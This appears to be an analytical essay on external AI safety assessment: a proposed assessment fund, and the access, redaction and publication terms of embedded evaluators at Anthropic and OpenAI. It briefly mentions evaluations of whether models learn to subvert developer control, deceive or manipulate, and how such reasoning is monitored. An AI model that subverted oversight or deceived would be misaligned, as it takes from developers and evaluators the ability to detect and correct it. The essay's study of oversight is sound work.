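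A ban on lead auditors holding shares would mainly affect former employees, whom evaluators want for their knowledge. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, and that people who leave usually can't sell them for some time. The ban would therefore act as a cooling-off period for those people. It would not stop a junior evaluator with shares from running the tests that the lead auditor relies on, so applying the rule to everyone who works on the audit would be safer.

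Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that the leading developers would pay into. The fund would select and pay the assessors, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be $9.5 million for a company that spent $19 billion and $50 million for one that spent $100 billion. Koivula and Tlaie compare these sums to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

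An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set the criteria for assessors and move them to a different company after a fixed period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

The proposal would let evaluators be paid without negotiating fees with the companies they assess, and make them less dependent on wealthy donors. But developers would still have considerable influence at the start. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. If contributions were voluntary, a company could stop paying after a bad report.

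METR has so far refused money from AI companies, and it might have to decide whether money from such a fund counts. The fund would not solve the problem of access on its own, because a developer that could no longer choose its assessor might still decide how much to show it. A law or a binding agreement would have to require the developer to admit whoever the fund sent.

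## What assessors inside AI companies may see and publish

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as their own employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in an essay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge, which thezvi dates to 12 September. Apollo Research understood the pledges to cover the training, evaluation and deployment of models.

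Evaluators wanted this access because they had often seen a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests this late could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it, and some dangers depend as much on how the company monitors a model as on the model itself. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from this argument, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

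### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic gave six METR employees inside access in October. Reuters reports that their access is roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, says Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison also suggests a danger that assessors may come to identify with the company, since the bank regulator Kwak describes, who told an executive "I'm one of you", probably worked on the premises too.

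Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms came out of a negotiation. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

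In its first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to say that this evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

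METR says much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Without seeing that evidence, readers can't tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did. They have to rely on METR's judgement, so any ties that could affect it matter more.

METR also writes that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" in the report. That sounds much broader than the categories in the October news stories. This assessment may have had its own terms, or the categories may cover more than their names suggest.

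### The first pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried a smaller version of embedding before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to review an internal OpenAI system. According to Reuters, the researchers could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises". They found flaws. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the safeguards it uses in practice, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

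OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the review ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the two nonprofits, METR and Redwood, could not independently disclose what it had redacted. On this point the terms were worse than METR's terms at Anthropic, where readers at least learnt that important evidence was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

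A confidential report can still make a system safer. OpenAI said the findings helped it strengthen its safeguards, and engineers repairing a flaw need the details more than the public does. But readers of a summary that the company could edit learn little about how bad the flaws were or whether OpenAI should have found them itself.

Time limits matter as well, because more access helps assessors little if they have no time to read what they already have. That summer, researchers from METR and Redwood separately investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that they at first had two days on site, and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice. They acknowledged that the volume of material had forced them to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

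On 22 September OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time to fix problems before the assessors publish. This delay is reasonable because describing an unrepaired flaw could help someone exploit it. But it needs a deadline, or a company could postpone an embarrassing report by repairing the flaw slowly.

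### Three dismissals

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that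 he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that they also denied being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns at OpenAI.

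OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note, which Financial Express printed in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They also said that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns, generally kept individual cases private, and was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

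Both sides connect the dismissals with the handling of information. They disagree about whether the three broke the rules or OpenAI used them as a pretext. Outsiders can't settle this while OpenAI declines to describe the breach, and each side has an interest in its own version.

The dismissals could affect evaluators whichever account is true, because an employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs, and doesn't know which of the colleagues' messages broke the rules, has good reason to tell evaluators as little as possible. Clear written rules about what staff may share would help honest employees either way.

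### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on scope, on-site security, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. The terms of the four agreements differ a good deal.

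Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' control, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, another summary of TechCrunch's reporting, states that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens the company's intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

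OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. According to a statement from Apollo that thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish what those employees say only if it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell the public and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the pilot. They are probably its best protection, because the ban on hiding unfavourable information is hard to enforce. Most bad news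 about an unreleased model is also confidential, so OpenAI will nearly always have a permitted reason to withhold it.

Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which its staff will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can see the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), selected evaluations, many transcripts of earlier tests and some safety documents. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

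Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at the company, then to executives and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

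Transluce has editorial control over its public report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, because Transluce could find something alarming in an internal model and be allowed to tell only OpenAI and its committee.

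METR has more freedom to direct its own work, but within a narrow subject. According to OpenAI's announcement, METR will assess misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for success. METR will set its own priorities and choose its own experiments, within that run and the agreed access. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

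Goodfire's main role seems to be helping OpenAI. Its researchers will analyse the inner workings of models so that OpenAI can monitor training and correct undesired behaviour. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the findings, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. If so, Goodfire showed some independence, but its owners might still want to keep a potential buyer happy.

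### Who checks for conflicts

Transluce says that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, among other things. A company has more reason to object to an assessor who once campaigned against it than to one who hopes to work for it, so it is a poor judge of the second kind of conflict. An outside body without that incentive could screen for conflicts of interest instead, and OpenAI could keep doing the security checks.

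OpenAI's protocols also provide for cool-off periods. These can protect OpenAI's secrets by keeping an assessor from moving to a rival developer, and Reuters reports that AI companies worry about this. To keep the prospect of a future job from influencing the assessment, a cool-off period must also cover moves to OpenAI and last long enough to make a difference.

### Why unplanned conversations matter

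Apollo's rule on interviews also covers employees who are not on the approved list. If one of them contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story.

An invented example shows why this could matter more than the number of interviews. Suppose 200 employees worked on a training run and five of them know about a serious problem. If Apollo interviewed ten of the 200 at random, and anyone who knew would tell it, Apollo would have about a 23 percent chance of learning of the problem. Suppose instead that there are no interviews, but each of the five has a 30 percent chance of approaching Apollo independently. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. If the prospect of OpenAI's involvement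 cuts each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance that at least one approaches Apollo falls to about 23 percent.

The real numbers could be very different, and ten interviews that OpenAI arranges are not a random sample. An approved list also has an advantage for employees, particularly after the October dismissals, because the people on it know they may talk.

### The pledge and the criticism

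Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx asked readers to imagine being an "employee" with no Slack who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

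Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". His dismissal gives him a reason to think badly of OpenAI, but Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees that its access falls short of what Altman promised, calling it "not comparable" to that of an employee. thezvi notes that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He still welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible partners and nobody had forced it to act.

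Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what the assessors examine, or set different terms for each of them. The first objection is strong, but the second is weaker because the four assessors are doing different work. Someone reviewing old test results may not need the same access as someone studying a training run.

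OpenAI replied through NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and help establish best practices. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the list and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. The agreement with Transluce gives this reply some support, since both sides intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

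The lack of standards explains less than OpenAI suggests. Evaluators had published several proposals by November, and METR had asked in October for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic had no agreed standard either when it gave METR much wider access. OpenAI is still offering less than Altman promised, though it could reasonably say that it wants to start small because a leak of its training methods would be damaging and impossible to undo.

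### The terms compared

In this table, "not reported" means that the statements and news reports quoted above don't give the term.

| Feature | Anthropic: METR | OpenAI: Apollo | OpenAI: Goodfire | OpenAI: METR | OpenAI: Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each team member |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | Not reported | Not reported | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
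| Access to information | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, with three exclusions | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved employees | "Deep access"; details not reported | One large training run, within agreed limits | A handful of models, with selected tests and documents |
| Freedom to publish | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Own conclusions; can explain the effect of redactions | Will publish some findings; terms not reported | Not reported | Own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
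| Limits on later employment | Not reported | OpenAI's protocols include cool-off periods | As for Apollo | As for Apollo | As for Apollo |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None reported | None | None, but full findings go to a committee that can delay one |

Rules about payment and later employment would make little difference to an assessor who owned no shares in OpenAI, knew nobody there and would never take a job with the company. She would still depend on the company in other ways.

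OpenAI chooses its assessors and can choose different ones next time, so even an assessor who doesn't care about her own next assignment could end her organization's access by writing a harsh report. A company that approves individual team members could also exclude her and keep working with her colleagues.

The company's control over information matters even if the assessor never wants to return. Like the schoolteacher on the hospital's ethics board, she may not know what to ask for. The right to publish refused requests helps only with material she has thought to request, and the employees who could tell her about other material may not be on the approved list.

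Redactions also make readers rely on the assessor. No one outside OpenAI can repeat an analysis of evidence the company has removed, as they could with the pollution readings in Gujarat, so a careful assessor and a careless one may publish reports that look much the same. An assessor who explains the effect of the redactions tells readers how cautious to be, but they still can't check her result.

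She also can't stop a release, so her findings matter only if she persuades somebody who can. At OpenAI, that could be the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's full findings. Transluce describes it as an independent committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.
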